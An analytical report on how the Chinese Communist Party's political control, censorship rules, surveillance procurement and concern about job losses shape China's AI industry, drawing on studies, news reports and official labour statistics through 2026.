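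It is less clear what these organisations do. In a state-owned company the Party organisation has seats on the board, but no rule requires this in a private one. Many observers think Party organisations in private firms mostly arrange social activities, while a good deal of research finds that they affect how companies are run, according to *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses*, a study for two Swedish research institutes (Almén and Carlsson, 2025). Many entrepreneurs join the Party themselves because membership brings political influence that helps their business.

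The Party's presence may even improve some decisions. Cheng and Li (2025), in *Political governance and corporate investment efficiency in China*, find that private firms with a larger share of Party directors invest more efficiently. This is evidence against the idea that political control always harms business. But these firms may invest more efficiently because their connections help them get loans and permits, so they can take up good projects that others have to pass over. In that case the advantage would come from favouritism, and the economy as a whole might not gain.

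Special management shares, or "golden shares", give the state more specific powers. A state body buys about 1% of a company or one of its subsidiaries and gets rights that such a small stake would not normally bring. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content. NZ Herald reports that a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over its video site and web browser. ByteDance and Weibo have similar arrangements.

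The state owns much larger stakes in some AI companies, but these don't necessarily carry special rights. Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* reports that a state internet fund had invested in more than 40 technology firms by 2022, including the AI company SenseTime. Most of these investments did not appear to be golden shares. The known golden shares are mostly in companies that publish news, video and social media. They mainly protect the Party's control of information and have probably done little harm so far to companies that develop AI models.

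The golden share began as a way to reduce state control. In 2015, Chinese officials discussed using it to keep a veto over large state companies while selling the government's majority stakes in them. The Party has since used it mainly to gain influence over companies that were already private.

### New support for entrepreneurs, and new limits on leaving

By 2025 the Party was courting entrepreneurs again. In February Xi met a group of them that included Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and in May a law to promote the private economy took effect. The government has good reason to want their help, because private companies make up more than 90% of China's high-tech firms, according to *Private firms turn key to innovation, jobs* (Cheng, 2025).

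But officials also began to treat the best AI engineers as national assets. In 2025 officials told leading founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval for any trip abroad. China has long had such rules for nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but applying them to private firms is unusual. Officials decide whom to restrict by how important each person seems to the country, not just by rank or employer.

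The restrictions grew in September, when the State Council brought in rules that let the authorities stop people from leaving the country if they break the regulations on technology exports. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes a political scientist in Singapore who warns that officials can easily stretch such vague terms. Two weeks later, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also had to ask permission to travel, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site relaying another Bloomberg report.

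These limits protect Chinese companies from losing technology and staff to foreign competitors. But they may also lead ambitious researchers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone puts them on a list, and make those already abroad less willing to return. This loss could take years to appear and will be hard to measure, because it will be mostly people who never joined a Chinese lab.

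The Manus case affected owners as well as staff. Manus makes AI agents that browse the web and write reports. Its parent company started in China in 2022 and raised $75 million in May 2025, in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then laid off its Chinese staff and moved to Singapore, which let it get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

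In the spring of 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, and the authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during an investigation. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that the founders then tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. To separate the two businesses, Manus deleted some of the data users had created since the sale (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By September Manus was independent again, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) says Tencent might become its largest shareholder.

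The order kept an American rival from owning an AI company and employing its engineers, and it may let a large Chinese company buy a stake that would otherwise have been unavailable to it. The founders and Meta lost most directly. Future founders also lose, because many start-ups plan to sell themselves to a larger company, and the richest buyers are American. Investors will pay less for a share in a Chinese start-up if it can no longer escape Beijing's control by moving to Singapore.

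The American government would be very unlikely to let a Chinese company buy a leading American AI firm either, and American rules helped push Manus out of China. The Chinese action differs in that it undid a completed sale of a company based in another country, and officials could pressure the founders in person.

The travel limits and the Manus order have a different purpose from the crackdown. Ant and Alibaba were powerful at home. Manus was a small company whose founders had no political following, but Beijing feared losing their skills to the United States. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a foreign rival makes a ruler keener on new technology, and China's leaders clearly want more AI. But the model does not consider that the ruler might guard the technology so closely that the people who produce it would rather work elsewhere.

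### Local officials

Provincial leaders control land, state companies and large budgets, so the Party tries to keep them from building lasting power bases. It appoints them from above, moves them between provinces and sends inspectors to investigate them.

Moving local leaders frequently adds to the waste in local AI spending, because they want something to show before they leave. Longer terms and more independence might lead to better investments, but would also make local leaders more powerful.

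Anti-corruption investigations have mixed effects. Detaining the Big Fund's former managers presumably protected public money and didn't stop the state from paying for chips. But such investigations also frighten honest officials, who may avoid unusual projects in case an inspector later asks why they approved them. Investors worry too, which may partly explain why Chinese chip shares fell after the Party announced its investigation of Chen Jining.

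American governors and mayors cause Washington the opposite problem, because they answer to their own voters and can refuse a federal priority, as many towns have done with data centres.

### The army

The army's loyalty matters most because it has the weapons. It belongs to the Party, not the state. Political officers share authority with commanders, and Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. By the end of January 2026 the Party had expelled or begun to investigate five of the six generals appointed to serve with him on the commission in 2022. They included Li Shangfu, who had run the department that buys the army's equipment, and Zhang Youxia, the army's highest-ranking officer. The charges against most of them centred on corruption, but the army's newspaper also accused Zhang of undermining the chairman's authority.

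The purges seem to have disrupted weapons purchases. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the arms revenues of China's largest producers fell by 10% in 2024, while those of the world's top 100 producers rose. It attributed the fall to contracts that the authorities postponed or cancelled after corruption allegations. These figures cover all arms, so they don't show how military AI fared. Postponed contracts may still go ahead, and perhaps more honest buyers will get better products.

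The purges and political supervision of the army could plausibly slow military AI, but public evidence on the subject is thin and does not clearly show either effect. New systems need senior officers who are willing to approve risky trials, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear will probably be more cautious. AI is also most useful in battle when junior commanders can act quickly on its output, which is difficult when their decisions require political supervision.

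Rivalry with the United States gives the Party a reason to strengthen the army. The Ideas Letter describes how the American war against Iraq in 1991 exposed the weakness of China's army, which a Chinese military expert later described as decades behind, and led China's leaders to order high-tech modernisation. The army still has strong reasons to adopt AI, and Xi has reasons to keep paying for it, but the officers who know most about modern weapons are also best able to threaten him.

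### Smart authoritarianism

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues that China's leaders have escaped what Samuel Huntington, also a political scientist, called the "king's dilemma". In this dilemma, tight control holds back innovation and growth, but relaxing it may release forces that bring down the regime. In Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), Lind writes that the Party managed this by combining firm political control with selective openness.

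In her account, the Party educated its workforce, kept the economy stable for investors and let businesspeople, students and scientists travel and join research networks abroad. It tolerated private companies and a limited kind of civil society, which also alerted it to problems. It replaced much open violence with subtler pressure. As evidence that this works, she cites Chinese leadership in electric cars, drones and telecoms equipment, the worldwide use of Chinese AI models, and China's entry into the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025.

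The end of the crackdown supports her, because the Party saw that control was doing too much harm and changed course. In January 2023, while regulators were winding the campaign down, the legislature invited a professor who told lawmakers that stifling platforms would stunt the digital economy. An analyst at Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, took this as a sign of official doubt about whether the campaign had been wise. In August 2024 the market regulator declared Alibaba's "rectification" over, as KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* reports, and support for entrepreneurs followed.

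Some of Lind's evidence is weaker. She writes that China rivals the United States in venture capital for AI, but estimates of private investment show a very large American lead. The innovation index is also weak evidence, because China rose only one place, from 11th in 2024 to 10th in 2025. MERICS's *Impatient for tech breakthroughs, the Communist Party is pushing aside private initiatives* uses China's slow progress on the same index to show that the Party's approach has had mixed results, but the change is too small to support either that argument or Lind's.

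The travel limits are a bigger problem for Lind's theory. She credits freedom to travel as one of the policies behind China's success, but the Party has partly withdrawn it for leading AI researchers. Lind could reply that a clever ruler tightens control in a few sensitive areas and relaxes it elsewhere. But if both relaxing and tightening control count as evidence that the Party adapts, no policy could count against the theory.

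### How to tell which view is right

China's AI models are six to nine months behind the best in the world while using a fraction of the compute, so the strongest form of the opposing view, that political control must stifle innovation, is wrong. The serious disagreement is over whether control slows China down for long, or whether the Party corrects its mistakes before they do much harm.

Data on new firms since 2022 could help test Lind's view. The study by Rong and colleagues ends that year, just before the government relented. If Lind is right, investment and new companies in the 41 affected industries should have caught up with the others once official policy changed. If they are still behind after several years of support, investors have probably concluded that the government could do the same again, and Xi's reassurances can't undo the damage.

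The Party's treatment of successful AI companies would be an even better test of these views. DeepSeek and its rivals are useful to the state and still small compared with Alibaba in 2020. If one of them gained hundreds of millions of users, large profits and a famous founder who disagreed with the government, the Party would, on Lind's view, step in only where the company caused a specific harm, and would leave it able to compete. On the opposing view, the Party would object to the company's independence itself, and would break it up or take control of it however well it behaved.

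We will probably learn the answer sooner from the travel limits. A government that adapts would shorten its lists or offer researchers something in return once labs began to lose recruits. Between May and September 2026, Beijing instead extended the limits to family members, and Bloomberg's sources expect it to add more people. Four months is too short for the damage to show, so this doesn't yet refute Lind. It would be strong evidence against her if Chinese researchers abroad stopped coming home and Beijing kept expanding the lists anyway.

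## Does control of information hold Chinese AI back or help it?

The Party's control of information makes Chinese chatbots less useful for discussing politics, but it has probably done little to reduce the general ability of Chinese models. The government relaxed its rules for chatbots within months of proposing them, and the rules don't apply to research or to most use inside companies. In facial recognition, the Party's wish to watch the public seems to have helped Chinese companies, because the police became important customers. Language models are less likely to benefit in the same way.

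### What a company must do before releasing a chatbot

China's first binding rules on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, took effect on 15 August 2023. The CAC, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies, including the NDRC. According to Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a company that offers a chatbot to the public has these main duties:

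1. It must take "effective measures" to improve the quality of its training data.
2. It must keep the chatbot's answers in line with "Core Socialist Values", a list of principles that the Party promotes. Banned content includes anything that incites subversion, promotes extremism or misleads people harmfully. The company is legally responsible as the producer of the content, even though users write the prompts.
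3. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a popular chatbot obviously could, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm.
4. It must sign an agreement with registered users that sets out each side's rights and duties.
5. After release, it must stop and remove any illegal output and report it to the CAC. Inspectors can ask about its training data and algorithms, and the company must help them.

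Companies must also label AI-generated content. This duty first appeared in a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which officials barely enforced. Sheehan describes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* how regulators made the requirement more precise over several years and settled the details in autumn 2025.

The duty to control answers is the hardest to meet. A website's operator can delete a banned article once someone finds it, but a chatbot can write a new version for the next user.

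However, the rules don't cover companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A lab can therefore train and test a model before it has to comply, and a factory can use one internally. Much of the adoption that the AI+ plan calls for will happen inside companies, where the rules mostly don't apply.

### How the rules softened after ChatGPT

The CAC published a much stricter draft in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese AI companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, commented on it, and the final version came out in July.

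| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve it |
| Illegal output | Prevent the model from producing it again within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000–100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination of the service | Suspension |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
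| Use outside public services | Unclear | Exempt |

The change to the training data rule mattered most because developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, and nobody could guarantee that all of it is accurate. The fines mattered much less, since the largest was only about $14,000.

The final rules are stricter than the draft in some ways. They make users responsible for what they generate, and Sun and Zeng think inspectors can now demand the actual training data and algorithms, whereas the draft required only descriptions.

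The government also changed who was in charge of AI policy. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT, China's leaders no longer wanted to leave it mainly to the CAC, a regulator focused on controlling content. They made the NDRC the coordinator, probably in the second half of 2023, though Sheehan isn't sure how the arrangement works. The CAC reportedly became much more willing to help companies comply with its rules.

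Singer and Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. The government regulated lightly until early 2020, cracked down on technology firms until late 2022, and then loosened its restrictions to revive growth and catch up. The fourth period began with DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, which sped up adoption and put China's models close to the best in the world. If leaders relax control when they feel behind, they may tighten it again once they feel secure. The mild rules of 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a Chinese company that had taken the lead.

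### What censorship costs the models

The most obvious drawback of information control is that Chinese models give evasive or one-sided answers about politics. This affects foreign users too, because the bias can be part of the model and not just a filter on the Chinese website. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites research by the China Media Project on companies abroad that used a DeepSeek model. Some tried to remove its pro-Party bias, not always successfully, and others didn't try. A company that wants a model to write software may not care how it answers questions about Taiwan, but a newspaper or a school probably would.

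It is harder to tell whether political training makes a model worse at other things. Censorship is unlikely to cause a large loss, because the best Chinese models are close behind America's despite China's shortage of compute, though distillation from American models could be hiding some of the loss.

To measure the loss directly, researchers would need to compare how well a model handles subjects such as coding, science and law with and without political training. Developers usually combine political training with the rest of a model's chatbot training, so a simple before-and-after test would mix the effects of the two.

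Registration doesn't seem to have delayed the first Chinese chatbots for long. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, 11 companies had registered and received approval to serve the public. They had waited longer for the rules themselves, since ChatGPT had been out for nine months by then, but they also needed some of that time to build their models. A company can keep training while it waits for approval, so it loses customers and feedback more than research time. Small companies probably suffer most, because they have fewer lawyers and less money to live on while they wait.

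Censorship also removes text that models could have learned from, probably most in Chinese writing about politics, recent history and the economy, and least in mathematics and programming. Developers can partly make up for the loss with foreign material. DeepSeek trains on public web pages and datasets, according to *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), a law paper published by the European Corporate Governance Institute.

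Control of information also protects Chinese companies from competition. The 2023 rules apply to any service that people in China can reach, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. Several foreign companies had already restricted Chinese users' access to avoid the rules, although Taobao, a shopping site, had ChatGPT logins on sale soon after the chatbot's release. Chinese labs therefore have a large home market with few foreign rivals. This hurts Chinese programmers and businesses, which can't easily use the best American models.

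### How police contracts helped facial recognition

Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out technologies that make a ruler more secure, such as facial recognition, which helps police identify protesters. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government keep control, and whether the government's purchases help the companies that make it.

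The researchers combined three kinds of records. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database that extracts events from news reports. Censorship could distort these counts, but the totals were similar to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. Government procurement records from 2013 to 2019 showed what the police bought. Software registrations showed what 7,837 facial-recognition companies produced, and 1,095 of them won at least one police contract.

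The first finding is that police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter, which is one standard deviation, its police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7.

A fast-growing city might have both more protests and a richer police force, which would produce the same pattern. The study therefore made a second estimate using only the unrest predicted from local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but there is no obvious reason it would change what the police buy. This estimate was nearly twice as large as the simple one. But the method splits the data at random, and across 100 different splits the typical result was only about a fifth larger, so the lower figure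 is probably safer.

The purchases also seem to have helped prevent unrest. Where police had built up one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that usually encourages unrest had a quarter less effect. Its effect was about half as large where police had bought more of both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone didn't reduce the weather's effect, and neither did AI bought by other parts of local government.

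The study then followed companies whose first government contract came from police in a place with recent unrest. Within two years they had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. The companies' output had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts, which makes it less likely that police chose companies that were about to succeed anyway.

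Any government contract might bring the same benefits. To check, Beraja and colleagues compared companies with police contracts to others whose first contract also came from a place with recent unrest, but from an agency such as a school or hospital. The companies with police contracts still released more software, by about four to ten products depending on the method. The difference was smallest when the comparison allowed for company size and contract value, and one of those estimates was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the amount of money police spend. Beraja and colleagues argue, reasonably, that adjusting for contract value removes part of the real effect, because money is one of the ways a contract helps.

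Police contracts also made companies three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. That is a large increase, since few of these companies export.

These results don't mean that repression made China a leader in AI, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim it did. They describe most of the new products as small inventions. They found no harm to facial-recognition companies without contracts, but they had no data on other kinds of AI, which may have lost engineers and investment to surveillance.

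### Did police data make the difference?

Police can give a company both money and access to data that nobody else has. A camera network films the same people many times from different angles, which is ideal for training facial recognition. In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to separate the value of the data from the other benefits of a police contract. They compared companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with many surveillance cameras per person with those whose first came from a prefecture with few. Both groups gained a police customer, so any difference between them should come mainly from the data.

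Over three years, the companies in places with many cameras released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20% on their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 52%. These companies were older and had more capital to begin with, but adjusting for those differences barely changed the result.

Even in places with few cameras, a police contract led to nearly six more commercial products over the same period. The extra data therefore explains only about a quarter of the total increase in places with many cameras. Contracts in places with few cameras also came with some data, so data could have contributed more than this.

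Cheng and Lim doubt that companies can use police data for their own products at all. They examined a contract under which Yitu, a facial-recognition company, supplied a railway police bureau. Yitu had to return all data, delete its own copies, and hand over the source code and technical documents it had written for the project, without keeping any. Huawei's contract to run cloud services for Sichuan province has similar terms and requires Huawei to pay 30% of the contract's value if it fails to return or destroy the data.

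Cheng and Lim think companies innovate after winning contracts because officials pay them to solve specific technical problems. One district government, for example, wanted a system that could compare 160 faces a second with video and recognise them with at least 99% accuracy. Companies can train such systems on public data, data they already own, or artificial images. A chip engineer at a leading AI company told Cheng and Lim that companies prefer these sources because they don't want to risk breaking the law.

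Beraja and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They point out that a company that can't keep the data may still be able to reuse an algorithm it trained on the data, which would help its commercial products just as much. Yitu's contract seems to prevent much of this too, but its engineers could still use what they had learned.

Two contracts are also a small sample compared with the 28,023 police contracts with facial-recognition companies that Beraja and colleagues counted, and Huawei's isn't for facial recognition. Contracts show what companies promised, and their employees are unlikely to tell a researcher that the company broke its promise. Cheng and Lim accept that some companies may have informal arrangements to share data.

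The two sides agree that government contracts led to new products but disagree about why. If the main cause was data from mass surveillance, a democracy would find the approach hard to copy without giving up a good deal of privacy. If it was money and demanding customers, any government could do the same, as the American military did when it paid for the research behind the internet. Judging by the companion study's numbers, data seems to have helped but not to have been the main cause.

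### From cameras to language models

The data in both studies by Beraja and colleagues predate ChatGPT, and language models differ from facial recognition in ways that make the same benefit less likely. The police control street video, which is scarce, whereas language models learn mostly from text and code that anyone can collect. The police were also major buyers of facial recognition, while private investors and customers pay for most of the work on Chinese language models.

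The Party also has different interests in facial recognition and chatbots. Facial recognition lets officials watch citizens without giving citizens anything new to read. A chatbot gives millions of people answers that no official has checked, so the Party has to restrain the same product it wants companies to improve. Language models could also help censors find forbidden posts, and their demand might support some companies. But a model good at spotting criticism of the Party isn't necessarily better at science or programming.

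The political risk of an AI agent depends on what it is used for. An agent that fixes software inside a company raises few political problems, and the 2023 rules mostly don't restrict such uses. The Party would worry much more about an agent that can run thousands of social media accounts.

Government data could become an advantage if officials released more of it. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. Court files, medical records and factory inspections could be very useful for specialised models. In its 2023 rules, the government promised an "orderly opening" of public data, but it treats information as a security matter and so has reasons to open it slowly. In this case secrecy probably holds Chinese AI back, since most companies can't use the data.

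Researchers could repeat the two studies on language models to test whether the findings still hold. They would need to know which companies won government contracts after 2022, what data those contracts gave them access to, and whether their models then improved faster than their rivals' on commercial work. Counting new products would no longer be enough, because a company can now build dozens of them on one model without improving the model.

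## Why do job losses worry the Party, and how much discontent is there?

Job losses worry the Party because its popularity depends on rising living standards, and because people who lose their jobs at the same time may protest together. Many Chinese workers are anxious about finding or keeping a job, but there is much less evidence that they blame AI, or that anger about AI has led to organised protest.

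### What makes unemployment dangerous

In *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, Scanlon (2026) calls the Party's performance legitimacy a "tacit bargain" with citizens. If living standards stop rising, people have nobody to blame but the Party.

AI could strain this bargain by raising output while reducing the need for workers. China's growth has reached most families through jobs and wages. If the gains from AI go mainly to the owners of companies, the economy could grow while many households become poorer. Stephen G. reports in *China on AI Job Loss* that a DeepSeek spokesperson told a conference in November 2025 that replacing "the vast majority of human jobs" would mean the AI revolution had succeeded. The spokesperson wanted AI companies to tell the public which jobs would go first.

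The Party can tolerate private complaints and even finds them useful. Someone who writes to a county office about an unpaid benefit alerts officials to a problem without posing a threat. If a hundred people gather outside the office with the same complaint, passers-by can see that the grievance is common, and one of the protesters may turn out to be good at organising. Layoffs are especially likely to produce such a crowd because the workers already know each other and lose their income on the same day.

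Companies seem to understand this. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) found that Chinese firms replacing staff with AI were making small cuts rather than mass layoffs.

### Letters to officials

Scanlon argues that fear of collective action makes Chinese local governments surprisingly responsive, and cites experiments in which they answered 36% of queries, compared with 22% in the United States. Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu (2023) report these figures in *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States*. In 2017 and 2018 they wrote to about 2,000 mayors' offices in each country and counted the replies that arrived within 90 days.

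But the letters asked how to start a factory in the city rather than complaining, so officials had no protest to fear. German cities answered 37% of them, which suggests that the American rate was low for reasons unrelated to democracy. The experiment does show that Chinese officials can have good reasons to answer the public without elections. They replied more often when the mayor was up for promotion, and more often about a factory for building materials than about a recycling business. Career incentives and pressure for growth explain these differences better than fear of unrest.

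An earlier experiment tested whether that fear makes local officials more responsive. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted requests on the websites of 2,103 Chinese counties for help getting a cash benefit for the poor. About a third answered the basic request. Some requests, chosen at random, also included a vague threat of collective action, and others a threat to complain to higher officials. Each threat raised the reply rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing Party member didn't raise it.

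The two threats worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that local officials fear a protest more than a report to their superiors. The two fears are also hard to separate, since a protest can ruin an official's career once superiors hear of it. But the threat of collective action did make officials more likely to reply publicly, perhaps to calm other people with the same problem.

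Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, sent more than 1,200 appeals to Chinese mayors' offices and found them about as responsive as similar offices in democracies. Constituency service tended to be better in places with more intense social conflict. Together, the last two studies are fairly good evidence that the possibility of unrest makes officials pay attention. But all three studies measured replies, and an official can reply politely without helping the writer.

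### The labour market in 2026

The main official figures don't show a jobs crisis. Urban unemployment was 5.1% in October 2026 and averaged 5.2% over the first ten months, the same as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). The government aims to keep the rate at around 5.5%.

Unemployment is much higher among young people. In October the rate was 17.2% for those aged 16 to 24, 7.3% for those aged 25 to 29, and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) ("October 2026 unemployment rates by age group"). The youngest group's rate rises every summer, when new graduates start looking for work. Cheng (2026), in *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, reports that it reached 18.9% in August, equalling the record from August 2025.

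An even higher youth unemployment figure, 21.3% in mid-2023, comes from a different series that included students who were looking for work. The statistics bureau stopped publishing the rate soon afterwards, and when it resumed several months later it left students out.

Leaving students out can change the rate a lot even if nobody gains or loses a job. Suppose a city has 1,000 young people who are working or looking for work, and 213 of them can't find any. The rate is 21.3%. If 300 of the 1,000 are students, including 90 of the unemployed, leaving them out gives 123 unemployed among 700, or 17.6%. The 18.9% rate of 2025 and 2026 therefore doesn't show that young people's prospects have improved since 2023. The bureau has a reasonable case for the new method, since a student who wants a weekend job is in less trouble than a graduate with no income. But it made the change just after the rate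 hit a record high that embarrassed the government, which gave people a reason to distrust the new figures.

Unemployment figures also don't measure the quality of work. A builder who now delivers meals counts as employed, even if the pay is uncertain. China has about 200 million gig workers, according to Stephen G., and many former construction and low-skilled manufacturing workers now drive for ride-hailing or delivery apps.

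Even people with steady jobs have reason to worry. Sheehan describes pay cuts and stalled promotions since the end of the Covid lockdowns. Some local governments are so short of money that they guarantee civil servants only three months' wages a year and try to pay six. A central bank survey in 2025 found people more pessimistic about jobs than ever before.

### AI or the property slump?

AI can't have caused the 2023 peak, because Chinese companies didn't get approval to offer chatbots to the public until later that summer. The property slump is a better explanation. When people stopped buying homes, builders and their suppliers needed fewer workers. Falling house prices made families poorer and less willing to spend, so shops and restaurants hired less too. Local governments also earned less from selling land, which left them less money for wages.

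AI has probably added to the problem since then, mainly in office work. Caixin Global's *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China* (2026) gives figures from Zhaopin, a large recruitment site, for the first quarter of 2026. Demand for people with skills in large language models rose by 73% from a year earlier, while demand fell by 29% for editors, 23% for customer service staff and 21% for visual designers. AI does these three jobs fairly well and lets a struggling company keep up its output with fewer people, so it is a likely cause. But companies also cut back on editors and designers when business is bad, and Caixin describes falling revenue and the slow economy as the main pressures.

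Researchers could separate the effects of AI from those of weak demand by comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't, within the same cities and industries. If a design firm stopped hiring illustrators but still hired salespeople, AI would be the more likely cause, whereas weak demand would be more likely if it stopped hiring both.

Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, thinks AI mostly reduces hiring for junior positions and has not caused mass layoffs, according to Caixin Global's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026). China's low unemployment among older workers fits this view. But youth unemployment was already high before companies used much AI, and the August rate was no higher in 2026 than in 2025, although AI had improved greatly in between.

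If Zhang is right, AI's effect on jobs may be less dangerous for the Party than its size suggests. Graduates who were never hired have no shared workplace and no employer to protest against. But they are young, educated and disappointed, and students led the protests of 1989.

Low wages in China could also soften the effect, because they mean automation doesn't always save money. One clothing manufacturer has left an automated production line idle because it costs too much to start up. The population is ageing too, so machines could eventually do the work of people who retire, but that will take decades, too late to help people who graduated in 2026 find work.

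### Wuhan's robotaxis

The best-known dispute over AI and jobs in China began in Wuhan, where the internet company Baidu had run driverless taxis under the name Apollo Go since August 2022. In late June 2024, a local taxi company published a letter about its drivers' falling incomes. According to Sheehan, most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, but people online seized on the part about robotaxis, which accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, meaning taking away their livelihoods.

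About two weeks later, one of Baidu's cars hit a jaywalking pedestrian. The pedestrian wasn't badly hurt, but the accident drew more attention to the argument about jobs, which became one of the most popular topics on Chinese social media.

Sheehan also heard an unconfirmed report that taxi drivers had held a kind of strike by repeatedly booking robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the service stopped working. He searched for evidence and found none. Censors may have removed it, though he thinks it would be unusual for them to remove all of it.

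The authorities then stopped approving new Apollo Go cars and expansion into more cities for several months in the second half of 2024, according to Scanlon. The timing suggests they were responding to public anger, although the accident may also have made them worry about safety. Apollo Go survived the pause, and in August 2025 Baidu's chief executive said each car in Wuhan was covering its direct operating costs, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) ("Can Wuhan's robotaxi model go national?").

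Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on 1 April 2026 for a different reason. The evening before, 80 to 100 cars had lost contact with Baidu's computers and stopped on some of the city's busiest roads. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) ("A hundred days since Apollo Go broke down in Wuhan") describes several rear-end collisions and passengers trapped on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

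Regulators told other robotaxi companies to check their own systems, and China stopped issuing robotaxi permits for several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* ("China allows robotaxis on the road again"; San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations had resumed by late July. In August, people in some outer districts of Wuhan could book Apollo Go cars again, though one user in Caidian district waited a long time without getting one, according to FintecDaily (2026). In November, local officials said Baidu was testing cars on the road to prepare for a gradual return to commercial service. Baidu's business was growing elsewhere, and orders for its fully driverless cars in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in the third quarter.

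Only the 2024 freeze is evidence that worries about jobs can slow AI in China. The 2026 suspension followed a technical failure that would have alarmed regulators in any country. Waymo's robotaxis had similar trouble in the United States in December 2025, when they stopped in the streets of San Francisco after a power cut switched off the traffic lights.

### What the experts and leaders think

The 2024 dispute seems to have affected policy far beyond Wuhan. Several influential people in Chinese AI policy separately told Sheehan that it had made officials take job losses seriously. He thinks this reaction was out of proportion to a few weeks of online anger, which is one reason he thinks the story of the strike could be true.

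Sheehan has also run two small surveys of Chinese specialists who advise the government and companies on AI. They ranked seven risks by how much each worried them over the next decade. AI's effect on jobs rose from sixth in early 2024 to second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the rest.

This is a large change, but Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific". Each had only about 12 participants, so replacing two or three could noticeably change the ranking. He chose people he could reach, and they may not have said what they believed. Job losses could also have moved up partly because the specialists became less worried about something else. The surveys are more convincing alongside government documents, which also began to discuss job losses more directly in 2025.

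Concern may have reached the top of the government. Semafor's *China tries to balances AI push with job displacement fears*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that He Lifeng, a vice premier who used to run the NDRC, asked large employers about job cuts and was "shaken" by their answers. Sheehan had heard that the vice premier was personally worried and had commissioned a study, but describes this as a rumour. The two accounts support each other, unless both came from the same people.

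Officials have acted as though the danger is real. Courts have ruled against companies that dismissed workers because AI could do their jobs, and in October 2026 the State Council issued guidelines to protect workers.

### How angry is the public?

There is little public evidence of protests about AI. In Wuhan, the confirmed opposition consisted of a company's letter and many online comments. Protest counts such as the one Beraja and colleagues used end in 2020, before the current wave of AI. Researchers would need more recent counts that also show how often protesters blamed AI rather than unpaid wages or a bankrupt developer.

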